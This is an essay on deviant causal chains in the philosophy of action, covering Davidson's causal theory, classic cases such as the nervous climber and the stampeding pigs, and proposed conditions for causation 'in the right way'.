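# Deviant causal chains: what separates acting for a reason from being caused by one

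## How a reason can cause an act without being the reason for it

In the philosophy of action, a deviant causal chain is a sequence of events in which a person's reasons cause the behaviour they would justify, but the person does not act for those reasons. The usual example is a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of his partner on the rope. This desire unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His reason for letting go caused him to let go, but he did not do it on purpose.

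Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left of my raising my arm once we take away the arm's going up. A sleeper's arm may jerk up because somebody tickles her, and when she is awake she may raise it to vote. Causalism, or the causal theory of action, is the view that these movements differ in their causes, and that behaviour is intentional action because the agent's mental states cause it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action*, this is possibly the most widespread theory of intentional action. Deviant chains are awkward for it because in them the agent's mental states cause the movement, but something needed for intentional action is still missing.

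### Three ways a reason can bear on an act

The same entry gives an everyday example. Larry goes to Gus the Barber. He wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He would also like a bottle of cream soda, and he believes that Gus sells it. We can add that the wallet Larry lost last week is under a chair in the shop, but he doesn't know this.

The wallet is a reason *there is* for Larry to go to the shop. It counts in favour of going whether or not he knows about it. The soda is a reason Larry *has*, because he wants it and thinks he would get it by going. But if the soda played no part in his going, and he went to have his hair cut, then the haircut is the reason *for which* he went.

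The wallet did not motivate Larry because he did not know about it. Alvarez (2013), in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, gives the example of a gardener who waters the plants at dusk because water evaporates quickly in bright sunshine. That fact cannot be the gardener's reason unless the gardener is somehow aware of it. It is harder to explain why the soda did not motivate Larry, since he was aware of it, it would justify the trip just as the haircut does, and he did make the trip.

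Philosophers also disagree about what a reason is. Alvarez holds that the gardener's reason is the fact about water, not the gardener's belief. Donald Davidson, the American philosopher whose usage shaped this debate, counts the desire and the belief as the reason. This disagreement matters less for deviant chains than one might expect, because a causal theorist can agree that reasons are the things that beliefs and desires represent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* points out, and still hold that the beliefs and desires cause the act. "Her reasons caused it" is then short for "her wanting this and believing that caused it".

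### Davidson's argument from "because"

The two papers that matter most for this subject are Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) and "Freedom to Act" (1973), both reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). When the first appeared, most philosophers of action were influenced by Wittgenstein and thought that a reason explains an act by making sense of it, not by causing it. A. I. Melden, for example, said so explicitly.

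Davidson starts from what he calls a primary reason, which consists of a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind (a desire, a sense of duty, a passing whim) and a belief that the particular act is of that kind. A primary reason explains an act only under certain descriptions. For example, someone flips a switch because she wants to turn on the light, and unknowingly alerts a prowler outside. Davidson counts this as one act with several descriptions. Her desire to turn on the light explains why she flipped the switch, but it is not her reason for alerting the prowler, which she did not do intentionally.

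Larry has two pairs of this kind. Each gives him some justification for going to Gus's, so justification alone cannot pick out the one he acted on. Davidson makes the general point that a person "can have a reason for an action, and perform the action", without that being the reason why he did it. Larry went *because* he wanted the haircut, not because he wanted the soda, and Davidson argues that the natural reading of "because" is causal. The desire for a haircut, with the matching belief, caused the trip, while the desire for soda was present but played no part in causing it.

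Melden's side held that a reason explains an act by placing it in a larger pattern. In his example, a driver approaching a turn knows that he ought to signal and that raising an arm is how one does it, and he raises his arm. Davidson replies that all of this could be true of a driver who raised his arm for some other reason, such as to wave to a friend. The pattern includes a reason and an act but leaves out how the reason bears on the act. Cause and effect is also a pattern, and one we already understand, so anyone who has a different pattern in mind needs to describe it.

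We can usually find out which reason Larry acted on by asking him. But Davidson imagines a man who poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and who may be wrong about which motive made him do it. If he can be wrong, there is a fact about which motive it was, and his sincere report does not settle it.

Davidson's argument for the causal reading works by elimination, so its strength depends entirely on the weakness of the alternatives. He recommends the reading "failing a satisfactory alternative", and Speaks (2004), in his lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, takes the main case for it to be that there is no real alternative. The argument therefore survives in the literature less as a proof than as Davidson's challenge to non-causalists to say what makes one of an agent's several reasons the one acted on. Some have tried to answer,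 mostly by appealing to the goal at which the behaviour aims.

Melden argued that reasons *could not* be causes. He held that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, and that wanting to signal is not logically distinct from signalling, since nobody signals intentionally without meaning to signal. Davidson replies that logical connections hold between descriptions, while causal connections hold between events. If A caused B, we can describe A as "the cause of B", which makes "the cause of B caused B" true by logic alone, but A and B are still two events and A still caused B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* gives the example of sunburn. A skin irritation is sunburn only if overexposure to the sun produced it, yet no one infers that the sun does not cause sunburn. Desires are less closely tied to acts than sunburn is to the sun, since a desire also shows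 itself in feelings and in other things the person does. Davidson's reply removes an objection to causalism but gives no reason to believe it, so the positive case still depends entirely on the "because" in explanations of action.

### The simple causal theory

If causation by the right desire and belief is what makes the haircut Larry's reason for going, it is tempting to turn this into a definition. The simple causal theory is the result. A person does something intentionally *if and only if*:

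1. she has a desire for some end;
2. she believes that doing this thing serves that end; and
3. the desire and the belief together cause the behaviour.

The last line must use "behaviour" or "bodily movement", not "action", or the definition would be circular. The theory also assumes, as Davidson did in 1963, that acting intentionally is the same as acting for a reason. He suggested that someone who acts "for no reason" has no reason beyond wanting to do the act.

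Davidson never asserted the whole biconditional. In a footnote to the 1963 paper he denies that his conditions are jointly sufficient, and Speaks reads the paper as giving only necessary conditions. In the introduction to his collected essays, Davidson recalls an "optimistic footnote" in the 1963 paper that looked forward to a statement of sufficient conditions, and he says that "Freedom to Act" contradicts it. The later paper contains two stories that the earlier one lacks.

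### The climber, the pigs and the nephew

Davidson's climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This desire and belief so unnerve him that he loosens his hold. Davidson says that the climber may not have chosen to loosen it or done so intentionally.

The climber meets all three conditions of the simple theory. He desires an end, he correctly believes that loosening his hold would serve it, and the desire and belief cause his hands to loosen. The theory therefore implies that he killed intentionally, although he only lost his nerve.

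Davidson thinks adding a step to the causal chain would not help. Suppose the climber's original want and belief must cause a further want, to loosen his hold, and that want must cause the movement. This still leaves open how the original want and belief caused the second want, and how the second want caused his hands to loosen. Either could happen through nervousness.

The other story in "Freedom to Act" is Daniel Bennett's. A man tries to kill someone by shooting at him. His bullet goes wide, but the shot frightens some wild pigs, which stampede and kill his victim by trampling him. The gunman wanted his victim dead, believed that firing would bring this about, and fired for that reason, and the firing did cause the death. Yet most people who discuss the case say he did not kill the man intentionally. Keil remarks in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* that the gunman wanted the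 victim's death but did not want *this* death, since he had not even noticed the pigs.

The two stories go wrong in different places. With the climber, the trouble lies between the mental state and the bodily movement, and this is *basic deviance*. With the gunman the movement is in perfect order: his finger pulled the trigger just as he meant it to. The trouble comes afterwards, between the bodily movement and its intended result, and this is *consequential deviance*. (Other writers speak of primary and secondary deviance, or of internal and external chains.)

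"Internal" and "external" are the least apt of these labels, because the distinction doesn't depend on whether the strange part of the chain happens inside the agent's body. Keil shows this with a case from Ralf Stoecker. A man tries to cure his own nausea with an injection. The substance does nothing, but he is so clumsy with the needle that the pain makes him vomit, and that cures him. Everything strange here happens inside his body, yet the case clearly belongs with the pigs, since he gave himself the injection on purpose. A better test is whether the agent did anything intentionally by making the movement. The gunman did, because his act was intentional under the descriptions "pulling the trigger" and "shooting at the victim". The climber's loosening grip was not intentional under any description, so by Davidson's own criterion it was not an action.

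Roderick Chisholm's 1966 example of a nephew who means to kill his uncle is older than both cases and harder to classify. In the version told in *Deviant causal chains and causal processes*, the prospect of the killing agitates the nephew until he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. Keil groups him with the gunman because he was at least driving intentionally. He was, but he was not driving that way *in order to* kill his uncle. Agitation comes between his reason for killing and the movement of his hands on the wheel, as it does with the climber. Luck then comes between the movement of the car and the death he wanted, as it does with the gunman. It seems best to say that the case contains both sorts of deviance, and that the labels apply to links in a causal chain rather than to whole cases.

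### What the cases refute

The simple theory makes two claims: that a person acts intentionally *if* a matching desire and belief cause the behaviour, and that a person acts intentionally *only if* they do. The climber is a counterexample to the first claim, because he has the desire and belief and they cause his behaviour, but he does not act intentionally. Refuting the second claim would require someone who acts intentionally although no desire or belief of hers causes what she does, and none of these stories contains such a person. Causation by reasons is therefore not sufficient for acting on them, but it may well be necessary, and these cases do not weaken Davidson's 1963 argument.

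How serious these cases are also depends on what is being defined. Both kinds of deviance yield counterexamples to a definition of doing some *particular* thing intentionally, such as killing one's enemy. If the definition covers only acting intentionally *at all*, the gunman is not a counterexample because, as Keil observes, he did act. Only basic deviance remains a problem, so the climber's case is the more serious of the two.

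Still, the causalist needs more than the "only if." Davidson objected to Melden that talk of patterns did not explain the "because" in "he did it because he had this reason," and he offered a causal explanation instead. But having a reason to loosen his hold caused the climber to loosen it, and this was not his reason for doing so. The "because" that links an agent to the reason for which he acts must therefore be narrower than "because" in general. The usual move is to write "cause *in the right way*" into the third condition. Speaks asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as that of his opponents. Until someone says what the right way is, it seems nearly as unexplained. The causalist can distinguish the haircut from the soda, which is one more case than his opponents can handle. For the climber, he so far has only a name for what is missing, and Davidson despaired of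 supplying more.

Deviant causal chains also occur in perception, memory and inference. The scene before my eyes could cause me to hallucinate, and the hallucination could happen to match the scene. Keil, who takes this case from David Lewis, thinks it is the closest parallel to deviance in action. The dictionary entry *Deviant Causal Chain* gives an example involving memory. I witness an event and write it down in a diary, and years later reading the page makes me think of the event. What I witnessed is the original cause of my thought, yet I may have forgotten the event entirely. In a case of inference, someone believes two premises, the combination frightens her, and in her fright she comes to believe the conclusion that follows from them, without having inferred it. In each case a state matches something and is causally connected to it, but this isn't enough for seeing, remembering or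 inferring. We should therefore be a little suspicious of a solution that works only for action cases such as the trembling hands, though the cases may have less in common than they appear to.

### What an adequate account has to do

Any account of "the right way" has to exclude the climber's case. But it should not exclude every case in which the agent is nervous, since a frightened man can also let go of a rope on purpose, and his fear may be part of why he does it.

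A theory that excludes the climber's case must not also exclude intentional acts done without deliberation, choice or decision. Davidson says the climber never chose to loosen his hold, but the lack of a choice can't be what sets his case apart. Melden's driver, on a road he has driven for years, may notice the turn coming up and signal without weighing the matter or making a choice. He still signals intentionally and for a reason. Davidson allows that a person may do a thing intentionally without ever having chosen, decided, tried or intended to do it. Much of what people do is like this, such as changing gear or catching a cup as it slides off the table.

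The account also has to explain "the right way" without assuming what it is meant to explain. It is true that the right way is the way in which reasons cause intentional actions, but that doesn't help anyone who can't yet tell whether the climber's act was intentional. An explanation in terms of control can be circular too, though less obviously. The climber did lose control of his hands, but if having control of them means being able to move them intentionally, the definition is circular. If it means only that some mechanism in the body regulates what happens, the definition is too weak, because the body also regulates its temperature, and that is not acting for a reason.

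## The proposal that the intention must cause the movement directly and as planned

In the simple causal theory, desire and belief cause the movement with no intention in between. The first repair requires that the desire and belief cause an intention, which then causes the movement. Davidson's climber "never chose" to loosen his hold, because his desire and belief upset him before he had made up his mind. He formed no intention, so the revised theory correctly classes his movement as unintentional.

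There are other reasons to add this step. Someone can want clean teeth for years and know that this takes a trip to the dentist without ever going. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action*, Michael Bratman argues that intentions, unlike desires, settle what a person will do. Davidson also came to accept that intentions help cause actions and are not reducible to beliefs and desires.

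But a small change to the story brings the problem back. Keil points out that the climber could form a proximal intention, an intention to let go now, and only then lose control of his hands. Magill retells a similar case from Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*. A man at a party is to spill his drink as the signal for a robbery. When the moment comes, he is so nervous that his hands tremble and the drink spills. His desire, belief and intention cause the movement, but he does not spill the drink on purpose.

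Some variants are easier. In Bernstein's version, in *Deviant Causation and the Law*, the mountaineer intends to drop his partner *eventually*, and merely forming this intention makes him lose his grip. A theory that requires an intention to act now excludes this case, but not Keil's, in which the climber had such an intention.

### Leaving no room for nerves

In Keil's version, the nerves come between the intention and the movement. Myles Brand excludes such cases by requiring what he calls proximate causation. In a passage that Keil quotes, Brand allows "no causal space" between the mental state and the start of the physiological chain that leads to the movement. According to the encyclopedia, Alfred Mele holds that a person does something intentionally only if forming the intention to do it is the proximate cause of her doing it. Dorothy Mitchell requires the intention to persist into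 the moment of acting. Magill reports her view that the intention precedes the movement by so little that the agent experiences the two together, which leaves no time for the causal chain to deviate.

How well these conditions work depends on where the nerves strike. Mele distinguishes four possibilities:

1. The climber forms the intention, but his brain sends no motor signals to his hands.
2. His brain sends the signals, but they never reach the muscles. They unnerve him instead, and the intention quickly disappears.
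3. The intention survives, but his nervousness deprives him for a moment of control over his hands.
4. The signals reach the muscles and his fingers start to open. This unnerves him, and his grip loosens because of the nervousness.

Mele says that the climber does not perform the action of dropping his partner in any of these cases. Brand's condition excludes the first, because nervousness comes between the intention and the beginning of the physiological chain. It is less clear that it excludes the second, where the intention directly triggers motor signals, which look like the beginning of such a chain, and the nervousness comes later. Mitchell's condition excludes the second case, because the intention is gone by the time the hands open, but it does not exclude the third, where the intention is still present but makes no difference to what the hands do.

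The fourth case is the hardest for all of them because the intention did start the movement. Mele excludes it because the later loosening is not a "direct ballistic continuation" of the earlier motion. That seems right, but his reason concerns how the movement continued, which a condition on how a movement begins can't capture.

Mele also describes agents whose motor system shuts down whenever something foreign interferes with its normal workings. A nervous climber built like this would not drop anyone. Mele says that he is stipulating this and leaves open whether human beings are built this way.

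### What counts as direct

Ordinary actions have intermediate causes too. When a woman raises her arm to vote, her intention leads to motor commands, which travel down nerves and contract the muscles that lift her arm. If "directly" means that nothing comes between the intention and the movement, the proposal wrongly implies that she does not raise her arm intentionally. This is Keil's main objection to Brand. A gap between the mental state and the movement does not normally stop the movement from being intentional, so Brand has to say what must not happen in the gap.

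A defender can reply that the motor commands are the first stage of the action, not something that precedes it. The intention then causes the action directly, even though it causes the arm's rising indirectly, so the voter still counts as acting. But in Mele's second case the climber's brain also sends motor commands, and the defender has to explain why those are not the first stage of an action. If the explanation is that they did not go on to produce the movement in the normal way, it uses the phrase that the proposal was meant to replace.

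In a remark Keil quotes, John Bishop asks whether the notion of a proximate cause makes any more sense than that of "proximate" points on a line. Between any two points on a line there is a third, and if causal processes are continuous in the same way, no cause is ever right next to its effect. If we instead divide the process into a few large events, such as the intention, the signal and the contraction, which event comes next depends on how coarsely we divide. With a fine division, the voter's intention is not the proximate cause of anything she does, and with a coarse enough one, the climber's nervousness becomes part of a single event called "his hands' loosening".

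Directness also seems not to be enough. According to Magill, Bishop replied to Mitchell that an intention that accompanies the movement could still, "at the very last minute", make the agent behave involuntarily in just the way he intended. The man at the party might have an odd nervous system, in which an intention to spill a drink makes his hand jerk. He feels no dread and has no time to think about the robbery. The jerk follows his intention at least as directly as an ordinary movement would, but it surprises him, and he did not do it on purpose. A defender could insist that something abnormal must have happened on the way from his brain to his hand. Perhaps so, but the defender would then be excluding the case because it is abnormal, not because something intervened.

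In *How Do We Ever Get Up?*, Keil considers the usual candidates for the proximate cause of action, such as volitions, motives and intentions, and finds that any of them can occur without the action following. But on a counterfactual account of causation (roughly, a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened), he argues, the onset of a desire can still cause an action without guaranteeing it, so there is no missing link between them to look for. I think causalists should accept this, but they must then give up hope of excluding the climber by finding a mental state so close to the movement that nothing can go wrong in between.

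Magill also objects that an intention that is bound to produce the act cannot be a reason for it. Reasons serve to recommend an act, and it is too late to recommend one that the agent can no longer fail to do. This objection is weaker, because a causalist can answer that the desire and the belief supplied the reason and that the intention only puts it into effect.

### Magill on what causes the nerves

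Magill asks what makes these people nervous. He argues that the immediate cause is the agent's *awareness* of what he is intending or thinking of doing, and that his intentions, or his desires and beliefs, cause the nervousness only indirectly. The man at the party trembles because he is thinking about what he is about to do. The chain therefore runs from the intention to an awareness of it, then to an unsteadying feeling, and then to the movement.

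If so, the right kind of cause would be something the agent is not directly aware of, because it could not then unnerve him. Magill proposes such a mechanism, which he calls the Will. It responds to the agent's attitudes by starting a pattern of instructions to the muscles, and the agent notices only the action once it is under way. When someone makes a fist, for example, he is aware of making it but not of anything that causes his fingers to close. The climber's nervousness loosens his grip without involving this mechanism.

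This describes what goes wrong with the climber and the man at the party more informatively than anything in Brand. It does not cover the man with the odd nervous system, whose jerk does not come from awareness of anything. Whatever connects his intention to his hand is also a mechanism that he cannot feel. Magill can reply that this mechanism is not the Will, because the Will must be "suitably responsive" to a person's attitudes in general, and this mechanism responds only to intentions to spill drinks. But then the responsiveness requirement excludes the case, and the agent's inability to feel the mechanism adds nothing.

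### Searle's self-referential intentions

John Searle, in *Intentionality* (1983), distinguishes a prior intention, which an agent forms before acting, from an *intention in action*, which is part of the acting itself. When someone raises her arm, the content of her intention in action is that her arm go up *as a result of this very intention*. Hauser, in *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with a case where somebody else forces her arm up. For Searle, the difference is that her intention plays no causal part in the forced movement.

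An intention in action needs no prior intention, so it can account for a driver who signals a turn without thinking about it. In a similar example from Magill, you go to the foot of the stairs to do a step exercise, start thinking about something else, and find yourself halfway up. You never planned to climb the stairs, but your movement was not involuntary.

For Searle, a prior intention normally causes an intention in action, which causes the movement. If the climber's prior intention frightens him and the fright loosens his hands, there is no intention in action, and he has not acted. But the fright can come one step later. Suppose he starts trying to let go, so that he now has an intention in action, and trying terrifies him so much that his hands fly open. He intended that his hands open because of this intention, and they did open because of it. The intention's self-referential content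 seems to be satisfied, even though he didn't let go intentionally.

Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, disagrees. In one of his cases, Robyn intends to wave her hand at her cat to get it off the windowsill. She knows that the cat lashes out, and reflecting on her intention makes her hand shake. The cat sees the shaking hand and jumps down. Barry holds that what happens in such cases is inconsistent with what the agent intended, since she intended to act partly because of that very intention. It is hard to see the inconsistency, since Robyn's hand did move because of her intention. One could add to the content of her intention that it should cause the movement *in the right way*, but this only moves the unexplained phrase from the theory into the intention.

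Searle adds a condition he calls "continuous efficacy of intentional content under its Intentional aspects". The intention must have an effect throughout the movement, and must do so by way of what it represents. This is an improvement because it covers the whole movement and so bears on Mele's fourth case. But what the climber's intention represented did have an effect. He lost his nerve because he intended to drop a man, and would have stayed calm if he had intended to retie his bootlace. Searle needs the content to shape the movement, not just frighten the agent. Some philosophers have tried to make this requirement precise by saying that the movement must vary with what the agent intends.

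Keil thinks that the condition amounts to Brand's when we apply it to the link between intention and movement. He finds it absurd when we apply it to what happens after the movement, because once the bullet has left the gun, the gunman can't do anything to make his intention more effective. Searle may only mean that the agent must keep control of what follows, but Keil objects that a causal theorist may not use the idea of control without analysing it.

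### Adding motor representations

A more recent attempt to repair the proposal draws on the psychology of movement. Picking up a cup requires more than the intention to do so. Something must also specify how the arm should extend and how the fingers should close, and psychologists call the states that do this motor representations. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, argue that these states are neither mere background conditions for action nor a kind of intention. Shepherd (2017), in *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention*, describes intentions and motor representations as working together, with the intention starting, sustaining and guiding the action.

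Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie (2019) use a model with three levels of intention. A *distal* intention sets a goal, such as attending a conference. A *proximal* intention fits the goal to the agent's situation. A *motor* intention controls the details of the movement from moment to moment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they locate deviance at the motor level. On this account, Keil's climber had the proximal intention to let go, but no motor intention to open his fingers controlled their movement.

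This account works only if the levels fit together, and Butterfill and Sinigaglia pointed out that it is not obvious how they do. The content of an intention can be put into a sentence, while a motor representation is more like a map than written directions. When the two match, it is often not by accident, so something must make them match. Butterfill and Sinigaglia call the problem of explaining how this happens the interface problem. It matters here because a lucky match would be another case of deviance.

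Chen (2025), in *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?*, published in the journal *Analítica*, reviews four solutions:

- Butterfill and Sinigaglia suggest that an intention can have the content "do *that*", where "that" picks out whatever the motor representation represents, much as one can say "follow *that* route" while pointing at a line on a map.
- Mylopoulos and Pacherie suggest that people have concepts of actions they are able to perform, and that each concept is tied to a stored motor schema, a general pattern for the order, speed and force of the movements.
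- Shepherd suggests that some intentions have contents of both sorts.
- Gabriele Ferretti and Silvano Zipoli Caiani suggest that intentions are already in a motor format.

Chen thinks that the first two and the last presuppose what they are meant to explain, since something must still select the right motor representation for a given intention. Shepherd's proposal draws on an experiment by Day and colleagues (2016), in which people aimed a cursor at a target while getting false visual feedback about where their hand was. They adapted without meaning to, and adapted less the further they aimed from where they had usually reported aiming. This supports a close connection between intentions and the motor system but, as Chen says, doesn't show that an intention has two formats.

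Chen's main objection would apply even if one of these solutions worked. John intends to go down on one knee to propose. The stress brings on cramps, which bring him to his knee so smoothly that he notices nothing unusual. His motor representation of kneeling is normal, and his movement matches both it and his intention. Jun's anxiety about his golf likewise makes his muscles tense and relax in exactly the pattern of his usual swing. Chen says that neither man acts intentionally. In a third case, a neurological condition causes a spasm that raises Jane's arm just as she is about to raise it to ask a question. The spasm has nothing to do with her intention, so this is a coincidence rather than a deviant chain, and any causal theory can exclude it.

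The cases of John and Jun show that it is not enough for a movement to match a motor representation. A defender of the proposal can accept this, because she can require the motor representation to produce the movement, and in John's case the cramps produced it instead. To answer her, Chen needs the deviation to come earlier, with stress producing a normal motor representation of kneeling, which then produces the kneeling. Chen considers this version only as something a critic might say, but it looks to me like the better objection. As Chen's own diagnosis implies, the motor system will carry out a motor representation whatever caused it, so we still have to ask whether the intention caused it in the right way. Davidson had already said that adding a want to the chain leaves two links to explain instead of one, and the same is true of adding a motor representation.

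The intuition is also weaker in this last version. If John's motor system guided him to the ground in the normal way, and he would have steadied himself had he slipped, it is less clear that he knelt unintentionally. Chen mentions an imaginary painter with Parkinson's disease whose hand stops shaking only when he is absorbed in painting. An unusual state of the nervous system makes his brushstrokes possible, but nobody would say that he paints unintentionally.

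Chen concludes that we should replace causalism with the view, inspired by Wayne Wu, that intentions *bias* motor representations and actions instead of causing them. I don't see how this avoids the problem, because biasing a process means having an effect on it, and nervousness can bias a process too.

### Events must follow the agent's plan

None of this helps with the gunman and the pigs, because his intention caused his finger to move in the right way. For cases like his, Mele and Paul Moser (1994) propose that a result of an agent's movements is intentional only if it comes about roughly as she planned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this requirement promising. The gunman's plan did not include a stampede, so he did not kill his victim intentionally.

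The same requirement may not exclude the climber's case. Although he didn't plan to lose his nerve, Ralf Stoecker, whom Keil quotes, observes that he had no expectations about what would make his grip loosen, and so no false ones. People plan what they will do with their hands, not how their intentions will get their hands to move. A plan can also include nervousness. In a story by Christopher Peacocke that Magill discusses, Freud's servant wants to break his master's vase, and he knows that once he has picked it up he will become so nervous that he drops it. He counts on this, so when he drops the vase everything goes according to plan. But Magill says, plausibly, that letting go was not an intentional action. The servant intended it to *happen*, and picking up the vase was how he made it happen.

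The plan requirement therefore applies only to consequences, and it is hard to say how close a match "roughly" requires. Keil notes that events always depart a little from what the agent expected, and that plans leave most details open. For example, a gunman may plan to kill his enemy by shooting him, and the shot may depart from that plan by a little or a lot.

In the first version, the bullet enters a finger's breadth to the left of where the shooter aimed, and he has killed the man intentionally. In the second, the bullet clips a twig and turns very slightly but still hits the man, and this killing seems just as intentional. In a parallel case from Carl Ginet, a goalkeeper's hand deflects the ball slightly, but it still goes in. Ginet and Keil agree that the striker scored intentionally.

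In the third version, the bullet is going wide but bounces off a slab of marble into the victim. People hesitate over this case. Bernstein says that the chain is arguably deviant, but also that the shooter is arguably guilty in law of the killing. The gunman's bullet killed his enemy, as he planned, but only because the marble happened to stand at the right angle. In the fourth, the bullet hits a boulder, which rolls down and crushes the victim. The shot causes his death, but he doesn't die of a gunshot wound, and it is harder to call this an intentional killing. In the fifth, the shot misses but wakes a second assassin, sent by another agency to kill the same man, and the second assassin shoots him dead. Bernstein counts the first assassin's act only as an attempt.

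The verdict changes somewhere between the twig and the boulder, but the gunman's plan doesn't determine where, because it included nothing about marble. If he had planned to kill his enemy with a direct hit, the ricochet would not have carried out his plan, but few people's plans are so specific.

There is also no single scale of similarity on which to draw a line. In the fifth version, the second assassin fires and the victim dies of a gunshot, as planned, so in that respect it is closer to the plan than the fourth. Yet the first gunman seems, if anything, less of a killer in the fifth. Bernstein distinguishes similarity in the process from similarity in the outcome, and doubts that anyone can give a precise measure of either. She imagines Maya, who plans to poison Tegan at ten o'clock as storm clouds roll in. Maya runs late, and at a quarter to eleven, under a clear sky, she pushes Tegan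 off a balcony. Almost nothing has gone as planned, but Maya surely killed Tegan intentionally, because she changed her plan and acted on the new one. The requirement therefore has to concern the plan that an agent is acting on at the time, and we would still lack a measure of how closely events match that plan.

Two philosophers have suggested other criteria. Ginet says only that the agent must not be too lucky. Christoph Lumer asks whether the agent would have acted in the same way if he had known about the complication beforehand. Keil adopts this test, and it works for the striker, who would have kicked the ball just the same. But a gunman who cares only that his enemy dies might also fire in the same way if he knew about the marble, or even about the pigs. Keil can rightly reply that the pigs would then have been part of his plan, so the case would no longer be deviant. However, the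 gunman in the original story did not know about the pigs, and the test was supposed to apply to his case. It seems to measure how much he minds about the route, and a person can be indifferent to the route without having brought about the result intentionally.

Luck can also keep an action from being intentional when events follow the plan exactly. Barry describes Andy, a terrible basketball player who believes that he is good at free throws. Andy flings the ball wildly and it veers off to the right. An onlooker falls over laughing and hits the switch of a fan, which blows the ball into the hoop. If there were no fan and one of Andy's wild throws happened to go in, the ball would go from his hands into the hoop with no detour, as he planned. This would satisfy the requirement that events follow the plan, but many people would still hesitate to say that he made the shot intentionally, because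 he has no idea how to make one.

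## The proposal that the movement must vary with what is intended

When people act normally, what they do depends closely on what exactly they intend. Several philosophers have proposed that this dependence is missing in cases of basic deviance. Andy's ball went in, but it would have veered to the right even if he had meant to bounce it off the backboard first. Similarly, once Davidson's climber loses his nerve, his hands open completely, and they would do so even if he had meant to give his partner only a few inches of slack.

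Magill contrasts this approach with the search for a cause after which nothing can go wrong. On this approach, any number of events may come between the intention and the movement, as long as the movement still varies with the intention's content.

We can't tell what is wrong from the climber's actual movement. He had no plan for how his intention would open his hands, so the steps between the intention and the movement could not depart from one. Pears makes the same point about bodily movements in general in *The Appropiate Causation of Intentional Basic Actions*. To find a mismatch in the climber's case, we have to ask what his hands would have done if he had intended something else.

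### Differential explanation

Christopher Peacocke turned this idea into a condition in *Holistic Explanation* (1979). He required that the agent's mental state *differentially explain* the movement. According to *The Agent's Role in the Causation of Action*, this means that a one-to-one function relates the mental state to the behaviour. In symbols, an intention with content *i* differentially explains a movement's having the feature *m* if and only if:

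1. the agent's having an intention with content *i* is a necessary part of the explanation of why the movement has *m*;
2. that explanation relies on a general principle *P*, and *P* contains a function *f* such that *m* = *f*(*i*); and
3. *f* is one-to-one, so that if *i*₁ and *i*₂ are different contents, *f*(*i*₁) and *f*(*i*₂) are different movements.

For the climber, *i* is how much he intends to loosen his grip, and *m* is how much it loosens. *P* is whatever generalisation explains the loosening, such as one about how his motor system carries out intentions or what fear does to his hands. The function *f* is the part of *P* that gives an amount of loosening for each amount intended. The explanation has to use *f*, because anyone can find a formula that fits a short list of intentions and movements, even if the movements were random spasms.

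Suppose three climbers each intend to loosen their grip by 10, 50 or 100 per cent. One is calm and another has lost his nerve completely. The third is squeamish and becomes more frightened the more he intends to loosen his grip.

| Intended loosening | Calm climber | Nervous climber | Squeamish climber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 100% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

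For the calm climber, *f*(*i*) = *i*. A man who loosens his grip by 12 per cent when he intends 10, and by 47 when he intends 50, is less exact but still meets the condition. For the nervous climber, *f*(*i*) = 100 whatever *i* is, so the function is not one-to-one. His intention explains why his grip loosened but not why it loosened by that amount. If both men intend to let go completely, their hands do the same thing, so only the other two rows distinguish them.

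The squeamish climber meets all three requirements, because his function, *f*(*i*) = 50 + *i*/2, is one-to-one and a principle about fear and grip could contain it. But if he intends to let go completely and fear opens his hands, he has no more let go on purpose than the nervous climber has. The condition must therefore also require that the movement fit the intention, as well as vary with it. In what follows, *sensitivity* means that the behaviour would have differed in matching ways if the content of the intention, or the circumstances, had differed.

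The one-to-one requirement is also too strong if *i* is everything the agent intends. Melden's driver raises his arm to signal a turn. If he had meant to wave to a friend, his arm might have gone up in the same way, but this doesn't make his signal unintentional. The natural repair is to restrict *i* to the part of the intention that concerns the movement.

However, the intention need not describe the movement. Pears discusses an experienced typist who types the letter S with the second finger of his left hand but could not say which finger he is using. He intends only to type the letter, but that intention determines which finger moves, since a different letter would have needed a different finger or a different reach. Sensitivity therefore works well for skilled and habitual acts, whereas a theory that required an explicit plan for each movement would exclude them.

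### Feedback and acts too fast for it

A person acting intentionally also adjusts her movements to the circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the nervous climber would move his hands in the same way if the rope were stickier, or if he realised that a safety latch fastened it to his hips, even though letting go would require different movements in either case.

John Bishop built this proposal into his account in *Natural Agency* (1989). He likens an agent to a servomechanism, a device that compares its output with a setting and corrects the difference, as cruise control does when a hill slows a car. Bishop thinks most intentional actions are *sustained* in this way. Suppose the calm climber intends to loosen his grip on a sticky rope by 50 per cent. His fingers open by the usual amount, he feels that his grip has loosened by only 30 per cent, and he opens them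 further.

Bishop defines a *basic* intentional action, such as raising an arm, which a person does not do by doing something else. In the definition that *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* quotes, a person performs such an action if and only if:

1. she has a basic intention to do it; and
2. this intention causes the appropriate behaviour through a mechanism that satisfies the sensitivity condition, and if the mechanism involves feedback, the feedback goes to her own central mental processes "if to anyone's".

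The last phrase deals with heteromesial chains, in which a second person's intentional action comes between the intention and the movement, and that person may receive the feedback instead of the agent. The phrase does not help exclude the nervous climber. If his nerves involve no feedback, he trivially meets the feedback requirement, so only the sensitivity condition excludes him.

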